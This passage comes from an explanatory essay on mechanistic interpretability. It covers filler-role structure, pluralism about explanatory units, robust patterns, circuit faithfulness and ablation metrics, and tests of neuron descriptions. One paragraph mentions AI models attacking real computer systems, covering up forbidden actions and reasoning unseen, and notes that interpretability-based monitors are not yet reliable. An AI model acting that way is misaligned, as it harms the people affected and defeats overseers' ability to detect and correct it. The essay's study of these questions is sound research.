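With the animals reversed, the rows are (1, 2) and (3, 1), so the two sentences have different grids. Simply adding the word vectors would give (3, 4) for both. A further linear step turns the grid into a vector of the network's size. This step usually mixes the entries, so someone reading one coordinate at a time would not notice the pairs.

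McCoy and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to the vectors inside trained networks, then replaced those vectors with the ones the formula produced. The networks' behaviour changed little, if at all. The researchers found this structure in seven language models and studied OpenAI's GPT-OSS most closely on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

They also edited the pairs. For the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's, and the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. A formula fitted without any sentence that had "scientist" as its subject still worked on sentences that did. This is hard to explain if, as a defender of ordinary features could say, the network learns each pair separately, with one direction for "clever" describing a subject and another for "clever" describing an object.

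The right unit here depends on the question. The filler may be enough to explain how a model represents that somebody is clever, but explaining how it represents who is clever requires both the filler and its role. The researchers chose which kind of structure to look for, so their success shows that fillers and roles are a good way to divide these vectors, but not whether another division would work as well.

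### Explanations without a fixed list of parts

For some purposes, researchers may not need to settle on units. Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced many of the results on features and attribution graphs, long aimed to break models down completely into understandable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now mostly favours work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also wants to describe what models are doing at different levels of abstraction.

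Part of the reason is that the urgent questions have changed. When a model attacks a real computer system or tries to cover up something it was not allowed to do, investigators want to know what it was "thinking" at the time. Newer models also do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Lindsey says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

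*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the *natural language autoencoder*, one of Anthropic's translation tools. It has two language models, one that turns an activation vector into a few paragraphs of text and another that tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, and the versions tested recovered 60 to 80% of the variance. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which is limited to a fixed dictionary, the tool can use any words that fit.

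In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The tool's text suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in another language.

The training does not require the text to be true, and some of it is false. Given a passage about a royal dynasty, the tool might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rely more on themes that recur across neighbouring words than on details. They also tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", they edited the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations.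 The rhyme changed as intended only about half the time.

To run that check, they still needed a direction in activation space, but one made specifically for it rather than taken from a dictionary. A monitor that only has to raise an alarm doesn't need units, as long as its warnings are accurate enough. But someone who claims that a particular thought *caused* a behaviour has to say what they would change in the network to test that claim.

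Other readout tools use a fixed vocabulary. The *Jacobian lens* estimates which words a middle layer is using from how small changes to that layer would affect later stages. In preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found that the lens revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably once they filtered out the noisiest positions in the text.

Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the curve detectors, argued in 2026 that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts we care about. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *I Can See Everything* that Cammarata thinks each neuron we understand narrows down what its neighbours could be doing. "Deception" may also turn out to consist of smaller pieces that nobody would have thought to look for. This is a serious objection to searching only for variables named in advance.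 It is a weaker objection to pluralism, since someone who understood the whole network would still have to pick out the parts that answer a given question.

### Does anything count as an element?

If relevance depends on who is asking, it may seem that anything could be an epistemically relevant element. An applicant might accept the explanation that the computer was in a bad mood. An engineer might find it convenient to talk about a "foolhardy" category whether or not the network has one.

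The pluralist can reply that the asker affects which patterns are relevant, but not which patterns exist. Kästner and Crook's definition already makes this distinction. Suppose you want to know whether the adding network works out b + c before adding a. The sum b + c would be relevant if the middle layer represented it. But the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both produce the activations (−0.6, 4.2) in that layer, even though b + c is 5 for the first and 4 for the second. Nothing in the layer can therefore represent b + c.

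Explanations that refer to things in the world can be wrong too. Zednik retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the friendly tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the enemy tanks in cloudy weather, so the network learned to recognise the weather. It would be wrong to say that the network recognises tanks, even if an officer wanted to hear that, because it would classify an enemy tank photographed in sunshine as friendly.

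Zednik's remark that many elements are equally "real" makes pluralism sound more permissive than it needs to be. A pluralist can reasonably accept physical, mathematical and psychological kinds of explanation without accepting every element proposed within each kind.

A harder problem for the pluralist is that two sets of units might both be present and both answer the same question. An engineer who wants to stop the loan program from penalising victims of fraud might be able to do so by changing either three neurons or one direction. Pluralism alone gives no reason to prefer one change over the other, but the engineer's purpose can, because one may alter other applicants' scores less.

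## What makes a pattern robust enough to explain behaviour

Researchers may prefer neurons, features, circuits or a choice that depends on the question, but they all want units that are really in the network. Kästner and Crook require an epistemically relevant element (ERE) to be a *robust* pattern that underlies or maintains the behaviour. They take the notion of a robust pattern from several philosophers, who do not all mean the same thing by it.

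### Three accounts of a real pattern

William Wimsatt calls something robust if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. We trust that a table is there partly because we can see and touch it, and it would be a strange coincidence if sight and touch were wrong in the same way. Methods that share a source of error can agree and still be wrong, as when two thermometers from the same faulty batch show the same wrong temperature. Wimsatt warned that this false robustness is easy to miss.

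Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses a different test. A pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than the data themselves, whether or not anyone has thought of it. For example, listing the colours of 1,000 squares in a row, each black or white, takes 1,000 bits. If the colours alternate in blocks of ten, with five exceptions, we can state the rule in perhaps 100 bits and the position of each exception in 10, for a total of 150. On this account, patterns come in degrees. Tyler Millhouse illustrates this on the website Geometry Matters with six increasingly noisy images, each 65 KB uncompressed. The cleanest compresses to 1 KB, the next to 19 KB, and the noisiest does not compress.

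Dennett's test is easy to pass. Data contain many patterns, and McAllister asks how to tell which of them is evidence of a phenomenon in the world. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be able to interpret the system that way. Researchers who test causal abstractions restrict themselves to simple mappings, such as rotations, for much the same reason.

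John Haugeland emphasised that patterns are candidates for recognition. Recognition is a skill that can go wrong, so it needs standards of correctness. Kästner and Haueis (2019), in *Discovering Patterns*, apply this idea to science. Researchers distinguish a pattern from its background and then work out which activities successfully identify its components. Earlier philosophers of mechanism had stressed either *ontic* norms, which concern what exists, or *epistemic* norms, which concern how people come to know and understand it. Kästner and Haueis consider the two equally important. An account of a circuit can therefore fail because the circuit does not exist, or because the circuit exists but the evidence for it is poor.

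### Where the accounts come apart

Information can be easy to detect in a system that does not use it. Hu and colleagues cite studies of human vision in which researchers could read the category of an object from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it. Language models also encode grammatical properties that they do not need for the task they were trained on. Several independent methods could detect such a property, which would make it robust in Wimsatt's sense, but it would not explain the model's behaviour.

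Conversely, stored information can determine a network's behaviour without containing a pattern in Dennett's sense. Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 random phone numbers. The numbers determine every answer the network gives, but they contain no pattern because no description of the list is much shorter than the list itself.

Compression doesn't guarantee understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define structure as compressibility but point out that a zip file is no easier to understand than the original. This is why it matters that Kästner and Crook also require a pattern to contribute to the behaviour and be relevant to someone's question.

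In practice, researchers combine several criteria, each of which can mislead.

| Criterion | Test | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Independent detection | Look for the unit with methods that share few assumptions | Similar methods can make the same mistake |
| Stability | Repeat the search with new inputs, new wording or a retrained network | A part that is active in every task is stable but says little about any one of them |
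| Effect of intervention | Remove or replace the unit and measure the output | The effect depends on the replacement, and other parts may compensate |
| Prediction | Forecast the network's behaviour on new cases, including its mistakes | The new cases may be too similar to the old ones |
| Reconstruction | Build the proposed mechanism and compare it with the network | Different mechanisms can give the same outputs |
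| Severe testing | Look for a result that would be unlikely if the explanation were false | The result may rule out only implausible rivals |

### Agreement between methods

Automated methods for finding circuits often disagree. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied two of them to five language models and six tasks. Both methods estimate a component's importance by multiplying how much its activation changes between two inputs by a measure of how sensitive the output is to that change. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of shared components by the number that appear in either circuit. Two circuits of 100 components each that share 50 would score 50 / 150 = 0.33.

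The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, whereas one method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the result more than the choice of task. This suggests that circuits of this kind are not robust, especially as the two methods are so similar that even agreement between them would have been only modest evidence of robustness.

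High overlap between circuits can also be misleading. *PAHQ* (2025) describes work by Michael Hanna and colleagues, who compared automatically discovered circuits with ones that people had worked out. Some automatic circuits shared 90% of their nodes with the human version but reproduced only 51% of the model's behaviour, or none of it. The missing 10% can include nodes that the rest of the circuit needs.

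### Which changes should not matter?

The circuit found for a task can depend on how the task is worded. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tested this on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the verb must agree with a singular or plural subject. They built the sentences from several templates and found a circuit for each sentence. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none between circuits from different groups.

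Wu and colleagues conclude that finding one circuit for a whole task may be infeasible. They consider this a serious shortcoming of current models and of how researchers define tasks. Others have proposed looking for a circuit for each template instead. If the network does use two mechanisms, an explanation that cites both is correct, and the instability is a discovery about the network. The instability would be a fault in the explanation only if someone had claimed that one circuit covers every wording.

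Barez and colleagues propose a score for whether a unit has a consistent effect across rewordings. If s is the effect of removing the unit, the score for one prompt is

1 − (variance of s) / (average of s²)

Suppose the effects on two rewordings are 2 and 4. Their variance is 1 and their average square is 10, so the score is 0.9. If the effects are 3 and −3, the variance and the average square are both 9, and the score is 0.

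If researchers rerun their method on the same network and get different units, as often happens with SAEs, they have reason to doubt that any one set is special. But if they train a new network and it contains a different circuit, the original circuit may still correctly explain the first network, although recurrence across networks matters for general theories. A pattern's stability can also depend on the level at which it is described. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same during training while the components that carried it out changed.

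A stable unit may still be uninformative. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks were highly consistent across examples of a task. With one method, a median of 89% of an example's circuit was components that recurred in at least half of the examples. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The components were important to the model in general, so they explained little about how it did any one task.

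### Faithfulness and completeness

Researchers usually judge a circuit by two interventions. They ablate everything outside the circuit to see whether it can produce the behaviour by itself, and they ablate the circuit to see how much of the behaviour remains. Let m be a measure of the behaviour, such as how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John". Let M be the full model, C the circuit alone, M∖C the model without the circuit, and ∅ the model with everything ablated. Arora and colleagues use definitions that come to

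faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5, the circuit alone 3.3, and the model without the circuit 1.2. Then

faithfulness = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8

completeness = (1.2 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.2

The ideal values are 1 and 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because a low score is good. A low score means that little of the behaviour remains once the circuit is removed.

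A circuit can have perfect faithfulness and the worst possible completeness. If a network has two copies of a mechanism and either is enough, a circuit with one copy has a faithfulness of 1. But removing that copy from the network changes nothing, so the circuit's completeness is also 1, the worst possible score. Hu and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in mice. While a mouse waits to move, both halves of its brain maintain activity related to the planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, the activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both, it did not recover before the waiting period ended.

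Other papers define these quantities differently. Barez and colleagues measure *sufficiency* as m(C) / m(M), which is 0.825 in the example, and *necessity* as 1 − m(M∖C) / m(M), which is 0.7. Neither formula subtracts the fully ablated score, so even an empty circuit would get a sufficiency of 0.5 / 4.0 = 0.125. Barez and colleagues also use "completeness" for how much of the behaviour a set of components explains, so a high score is good. Readers cannot compare two papers' scores without checking the formulas.

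A circuit's score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose a model's preference for the right answer is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, a circuit's is 3.2 and 0.5, and the fully ablated score is zero. If we average first, the circuit recovers 1.85 / 2.05, or 90%. If we divide first, it recovers 80% and 500%, which average to 290%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found scores in the tens of thousands of percent for single prompts. Wu and colleagues explain that extreme scores tend to occur when the model's own preference is weak, because the formula divides by it. They consider most such scores harmless, but an average can still hide prompts on which a circuit does badly.

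A faithfulness score above 1 can result from leaving out components that work against the right answer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a benchmark with two measures, one that rewards high faithfulness and one that rewards faithfulness close to 1. A circuit that scores 1.3 would rank above a perfect copy of the model on the first measure but below it on the second. The second measure is better for judging explanations, because components that work against the right answer are part of how the model reaches it.

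### What replaces an ablated part

These scores also depend on what researchers replace the ablated parts with. They can use zeros, averages, or a part's activation from another input, which is called *resampling*. Zeros remove everything a part contributes, whereas averages and resampled activations keep what the inputs have in common.

Miller and colleagues show the difference with a tiny transformer that computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. Researchers compiled it from a written program, so they know its algorithm. One of its attention heads uses each character's position, which is the same for every input. Swapping in activations from another input leaves this information intact, so the connection that carries it seems unnecessary, whereas replacing the activations with zeros destroys the information and makes the connection seem essential. Earlier researchers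 had tested three automated circuit-finding methods that relied on swapping, but had judged them against the circuit that zeros would give, so the methods appeared to miss part of it. When Miller and colleagues judged them against the circuit that swapping would give, all three could recover it perfectly.

The choice of ablation method also affects scores for circuits in trained models. Kevin Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 small recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name when they replaced whole heads with averages at particular word positions. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated individual connections at those positions, the median score rose well above 100%. Some other ablation choices gave scores below 0%.

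Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly determines the task. Replacing activations with zeros is suited to studying how the model decides to produce a name at all, while replacing them with averages takes that decision for granted and is suited to studying how the model picks the right name. This fits the pluralist view that the relevant parts depend on the question, but it means a circuit has no single faithfulness score.

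Ablation also changes the conditions under which the remaining parts operate. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this *context distortion*. They took previously identified circuits and made alternatives of the same size by swapping some of their parts. For each pair of alternatives, they checked whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was also better at reproducing the model's answers to new prompts. The table shows how often the score favoured the worse circuit.

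| Task | Swapped activations | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Completing a range of years with a later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing the documentation of a Python function | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Predicting the letters of an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On the task with years, when zeros led to the wrong choice, the chosen circuit reproduced on average 26 percentage points fewer of the answers than the other one. But when Geng and colleagues compared the alternatives with the original circuit for choosing names, zeros led to the worse choice in only 3.9% of pairs, compared with 33.9% for averages.

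Swapping has the best results in the table, but Geng and colleagues also used swapped activations to measure how well each circuit reproduced the model's answers. This gives swapping a built-in advantage, so the results cannot establish that it comes closest to the truth. Their evidence for context distortion is stronger. When they restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 selected cases where the score had ranked the worse circuit higher, the ranking reversed in 96.

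Some tests are also harder to pass than others. In early experiments for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), swapping in activations made good scores easier to get, but the researchers found the resulting circuits unsatisfying and used averages instead. A stricter method, *causal scrubbing*, replaces each activation with one from another input that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. Even one of its conditions proved much harder to satisfy.

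### New cases, copies and rivals

A good explanation should predict what the network will do on new inputs, including when it will make mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore compares a circuit's answers with the model's own answers rather than the correct ones. If a model gets 90 questions out of 100 right and its supposed circuit gets all 100 right, the circuit fails to explain the ten errors. Barez and colleagues suggest also measuring how much better people predict the model's behaviour when they have the explanation. Either test is weak if the new inputs resemble the old ones. A circuit for one sentence template could pass on a thousand new sentences built from that template but fail on sentences built from another.

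Building a working copy of a proposed mechanism, as researchers did for the curve detectors, doesn't show that the network does the job the same way. For example, one program might work out 3 × 4 by adding 4 three times, while another might look up the answer in a table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate steps match as well. The adding program produces 4 and 8 before 12, so its intermediate values would distinguish it from the table.

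The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test *severe* if a false hypothesis would very probably fail it. How severe a test is depends on the ways the hypothesis might be false. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperforms all 100. This rules out the possibility that just any set of that size would have done as well.

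Researchers search for circuits that score well rather than picking them at random, and the best of 1,000 useless candidates will beat nearly all the others by luck. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) deals with this by repeating the whole search on data with the labels exchanged within pairs of examples, then checking whether the real result still stands out. This test is much harder to pass, but passing it does not show that the parts found are the only ones that would pass, or that all of them are needed.

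The most informative tests set an explanation against a plausible rival, such as the possibility that the curve detectors were really responding to clocks.

### Proposed standards of evidence

Barez and colleagues recommend judging every method on five dimensions: whether its importance scores match the measured effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour it accounts for, how stable its results are, whether the parts it finds are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour, and whether people can understand and use the explanation. They also recommend comparing results with simple baselines, such as random directions and single neurons, and reporting all five dimensions, including failures. They write that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour. They acknowledge that any pass mark may be arbitrary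 and that testing all five dimensions takes a lot of resources.

Joshi and colleagues focus on matching claims to evidence. They distinguish three kinds of claim, using a chatbot's refusals to answer harmful requests as an example. If a layer's activations predict refusal, researchers can claim that information about refusal is available in that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can claim an effect, but only for the kinds of prompts and changes they tested. They need still stronger evidence to claim that a particular change would have prevented a particular harmful answer. By this standard, ablating a circuit shows that it has an effect, but not that the behaviour depends only on that circuit.

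Hu and colleagues add that the effect of disturbing a part does not reveal what the part does. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing, but permanently damaging it disrupts singing only temporarily. The sudden change also disturbs other regions, so the first result alone would exaggerate the region's role. They advise researchers to state what operation they think a part performs, then predict which later quantities should change when they disturb it and which should not. They also want researchers to treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis to test.

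These proposals all require more than one kind of evidence, but some of their criteria remain in dispute. Researchers have not settled on a method of ablation, and if Miller and colleagues are right, they should not expect one method to suit every question. Human understanding is a doubtful test of whether a pattern is real, because on Dennett's account a pattern can exist without anyone recognising it. Understanding fits better with Kästner and Crook's requirement that the pattern be relevant to someone. It is also unclear how far researchers can rule out rival explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that each network contains a single underlying explanation of its behaviour, which a good account should match. Joshi and colleagues think that evidence can usually narrow the possibilities only to a group of explanations that the available experiments cannot tell apart.

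## Whether a neuron's responses show what it contributes

Most descriptions of neurons, from "curve detector" to the labels GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2 XL, are about what a neuron responds to. Rabiza's doubt is instead about how a neuron's function contributes to the behaviour of the whole network. Defenders and critics of neurons first disagree over whether a neuron's responses are a good guide to that contribution.

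### Response, information and effect

What a neuron responds to, what information it carries and what effect it has are different things. Suppose a network sorts pictures of cats, dogs and horses. One neuron has an activation of 1 on every horse and 0 on everything else. Another has 1 on cats, 2 on dogs and 3 on horses. The first is easier to label because it responds only to horses. But the second carries more information, since its activation identifies the animal, while the first has the same activation for cats and dogs.

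A neuron's responses do not show what it contributes to the network's output. If a neuron responds to horses but every weight leading out of it is zero, it contributes nothing. If its only strong weight is a negative one to the "dog" output, it lowers that output and does not directly raise the "horse" output. A neuron with an activation of 1 on every picture carries no information about the picture, but if its weight to the "cat" output is 5, setting the neuron to zero lowers that output by 5 every time.

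Each property has its own measure. For responses, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used a *class selectivity* index:

(highest class average − average for the other classes) / (highest class average + average for the other classes)

The horse neuron scores 1, and the more informative neuron scores only (3 − 1.5) / (3 + 1.5) = 0.33. Researchers measure how informative a neuron is with *mutual information*, which is how much knowing its activation reduces uncertainty about the class. Knauer and Rodner used mutual information to search for grandmother cells in TabPFN, but did not test whether the neurons they found affected its predictions. Testing for effects requires an intervention, such as ablation.

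Selectivity and mutual information can move in opposite directions in real networks. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales activations, made the channels of an image classifier less selective but increased their mutual information with the class.

### Reading a neuron from its strongest examples

The quickest way to label a neuron is to look at the inputs that activate it most. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues did this for a network that classifies handwritten digits and for AlexNet. The top images for a single unit had something visible in common, such as a stroke in the same place, but so did the top images for a random direction in activation space. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole and not in its individual units.

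They had judged the images by eye. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) used labelled concepts instead, and found that single units matched them better than random directions did. Both results can be true, because the images that activate a direction most strongly may share a theme for almost any direction, while fewer directions track a concept closely across a whole dataset.

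In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found out why themes are so easy to see. For each of 25 neurons in the language model BERT, they looked at the ten sentences that most activated it in each of four collections of text. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from one set of Wikipedia sentences described events on particular dates, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. On average, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

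| What the annotators saw | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top ten sentences for a neuron | 80% |
| Top ten sentences for a random direction | 82% |
| Ten random sentences | 14% |

Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and sentences close together there tend to be similar. The sentences furthest along any direction are often close together, so they share a theme because of where they are in the space, not because the direction represents it. The same direction can therefore produce different themes in different collections, just as the northernmost towns are fishing ports in Norway and Alpine villages in Italy.

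Some meanings held across all four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened in any one collection for 23 to 30% of the pairs of neurons and words they examined, and in all four for 1.9%, a small share but far more than chance would produce. Their "neurons" were coordinates of the vector BERT's final layer produces for a marker at the start of the sentence. As with TabPFN, there is less reason to expect single meanings there than inside an MLP block, so the study gives more reason to doubt the method than to doubt that neurons have single meanings.

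Feature visualisations, artificial pictures that activate a unit as strongly as possible, do not depend on the choice of dataset, but they can be manipulated. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos and colleagues added a "fooling circuit" to an image classifier that made the units' visualisations show whatever the researchers wanted, including the Mona Lisa, while the classifier stayed as accurate as before. This works because visualisations look nothing like photographs, so a unit can respond differently to the two. Researchers had to build the circuit, so the result does not show that ordinary training produces anything like it, but it does show that a visualisation alone is poor evidence of what a unit does on real photographs. The researchers who studied curve detectors had checked their visualisations against photographs and drawings.

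### Testing the descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of GPT-4's highest-scoring descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, all rated at least 0.8. They wrote new sentences containing things each description covered, and the neurons were active on 64% of them. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated each neuron, and the descriptions covered only 50% of those. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence but active in another about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The descriptions still did much better than descriptions paired with random neurons, with a combined score of 0.56 compared with 0, on a scale from 0 to 1.

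The original scores were so much higher because Bills and colleagues tested each neuron's description on five excerpts that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts mentions it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the test can't show that half the description is wrong.

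To test whether scores favour descriptions that are too narrow or too broad, Oikarinen and colleagues took the correct concept for a neuron and either deleted half its labels at random or added an equal number of wrong ones. A sound score should fall in both cases, but accuracy often barely changes when the concept is rare. If 100 inputs out of 10,000 contain the concept, adding 100 wrong labels lowers accuracy from 100% to 99%, whereas the overlap score from network dissection falls from 1 to 0.5. When they added wrong labels, correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons on a random sample of inputs, but for only 60% on a sample weighted towards strong activations.

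They also scored neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in a classifier's last layer, which each stand for one class. Correlation was the best method for ranking the right descriptions above wrong ones. So researchers in 2026 can check a description much better than Bills and colleagues could. But these tests measure only how well a description predicts a neuron's activation, not whether the neuron has any effect.

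### Easy features hide hard ones

A description of a neuron can score very well and still leave out half of what the neuron does. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that computes the answers to two yes-or-no questions about its input. One answer depends on a simple feature and the other on a complicated combination of inputs. The network gets both right on all new examples, and its last step treats them in the same way. Yet in the layer just before that step, the simple feature accounts for over 50% of the variance and the complicated one for about 5%. Most single units respond to the simple feature, and even those that carry information about the complicated one tend to vary more with the simple one.

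A made-up pair of neurons shows what this does to a label. Let E be the easy feature and H the hard one, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability and independently of each other. The activations, leaving out constants, are

first neuron = 3E + H

second neuron = 3E − H

E accounts for 9/10 of each neuron's variance, so a description that mentioned only E would predict either neuron's activation with a correlation of about 0.95, well above the 0.8 that Bills and colleagues treated as a good score. But subtracting the second neuron from the first gives 2H, so the next layer can compute H, the hard feature, exactly from these two neurons. Someone who relied on the descriptions would conclude that the network had no access to H.

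The imbalance arises partly because networks tend to learn easy features first. When researchers trained a network on the hard feature before the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close. Lampinen and colleagues worry about a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features that produce the strongest signals and overlook equally important ones. SAEs carry the same risk because they are trained to reconstruct variance.

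### Why removing one neuron can mislead

If a neuron's responses are an unreliable guide to its effects, we can instead remove the neuron and see what changes. This works well when neurons' contributions add together, but it can fail badly when they don't. For example, suppose two neurons, a and b, both have an activation of 1, and the output is either the larger or the smaller of the two activations.

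| Output | Intact | Without a | Without b | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| min(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the output is the maximum of the two neurons' activations, removing either neuron changes nothing, so each seems useless, but removing both eliminates the output. When the output is the minimum, removing either neuron eliminates it, so their separate effects add up to 2, twice the original output.

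One could remove the neurons one after the other, in both possible orders, and average each neuron's effect. Each neuron then gets 0.5 in both rows, and the effects now add up to 1. But the averages are the same whether the two neurons can replace each other or need each other, and an engineer deciding what to switch off would most want to know which is the case.

Training can create the first situation. *Dropout* switches off random units during training so that the network cannot depend too much on any of them. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can withstand this by copying the same information into several units.

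A network can also compensate when we remove a neuron. Let a be 2, let a later neuron compute b = ReLU(2 − a), and let the output be a + b. Normally b is 0 and a supplies the whole output of 2. If we remove a, b rises to 2 and the output stays the same. As with the maximum, removing either neuron alone has no effect, and removing both reduces the output to 0. But here b contributes nothing until we remove a. To tell the cases apart, we can hold b at its normal value while removing a. The output then falls to 0 here, but stays at 1 for the maximum. Attention heads can compensate too, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing the right name.

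### The dispute over selective neurons

Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more than others by ablating units (setting them to zero) one at a time in three image classifiers. They treated each channel of the convolutional networks as a unit. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network for small colour pictures it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, mainly in the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on the large ImageNet collection, selective units were no more important than the rest. Morcos and colleagues warn that trying to understand networks through their highly selective units may be misleading.

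Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Their main example is a unit that responds to beds, in a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A fall of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by more than 10 points.

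Almost any damage to a network will look large if you measure it on the worst-hit of 365 classes. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed random directions for comparison, and found that the damage from removing units was more concentrated on particular classes. The affected classes made sense given what the units responded to. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, and also affected fountains and hot springs. A simple classifier given measures of what a unit responded to could predict which class would lose the most accuracy about 39% of the time, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. So a unit's responses are evidence about the effect of removing it, though this prediction was wrong more often than right.

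They also removed units in groups, choosing the units whose removal most reduced performance on a given class. Removing five lowered performance on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by over 40, while removing random units made a negligible difference. The network's ability to recognize a class is therefore spread over a modest number of units, few enough for a person to inspect.

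Zhou and colleagues confirmed the original finding about overall accuracy, so the two papers disagree only about how to interpret it. Neither shows whether a network *needs* selective units. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablation tests only what a trained network depends on. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos therefore penalised class selectivity during training, and found that networks do not need to learn it and sometimes do better without it. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity does matter in the first stages of learning. These findings are about how networks could have turned out. If a particular network uses a bed unit to recognise bedrooms, that unit is part of the explanation even if another network could have managed without one.

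All of this work concerns selectivity for the classes a network has to name. Morcos and colleagues note that they did not test selectivity for simpler features, such as curves.

### From descriptions to effects in a language model

Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4's descriptions identify the neurons that matter for a task. Suppose GPT-2 XL reads "The year after 2023 is", but the researchers set some of its neurons to the values they would take for the year 2000. If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer "2001". They made similar swaps in tasks such as converting miles, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. They compared three ways of choosing the neurons: by GPT-4's descriptions, at random, and by how strongly the neurons responded to the relevant words in the test sentences and how weakly to other words.

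The descriptions did about as well as random choice on most tasks. They did better for numbers, but still far worse than the third method. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the best-matching responses accounted for 80% of the effect.

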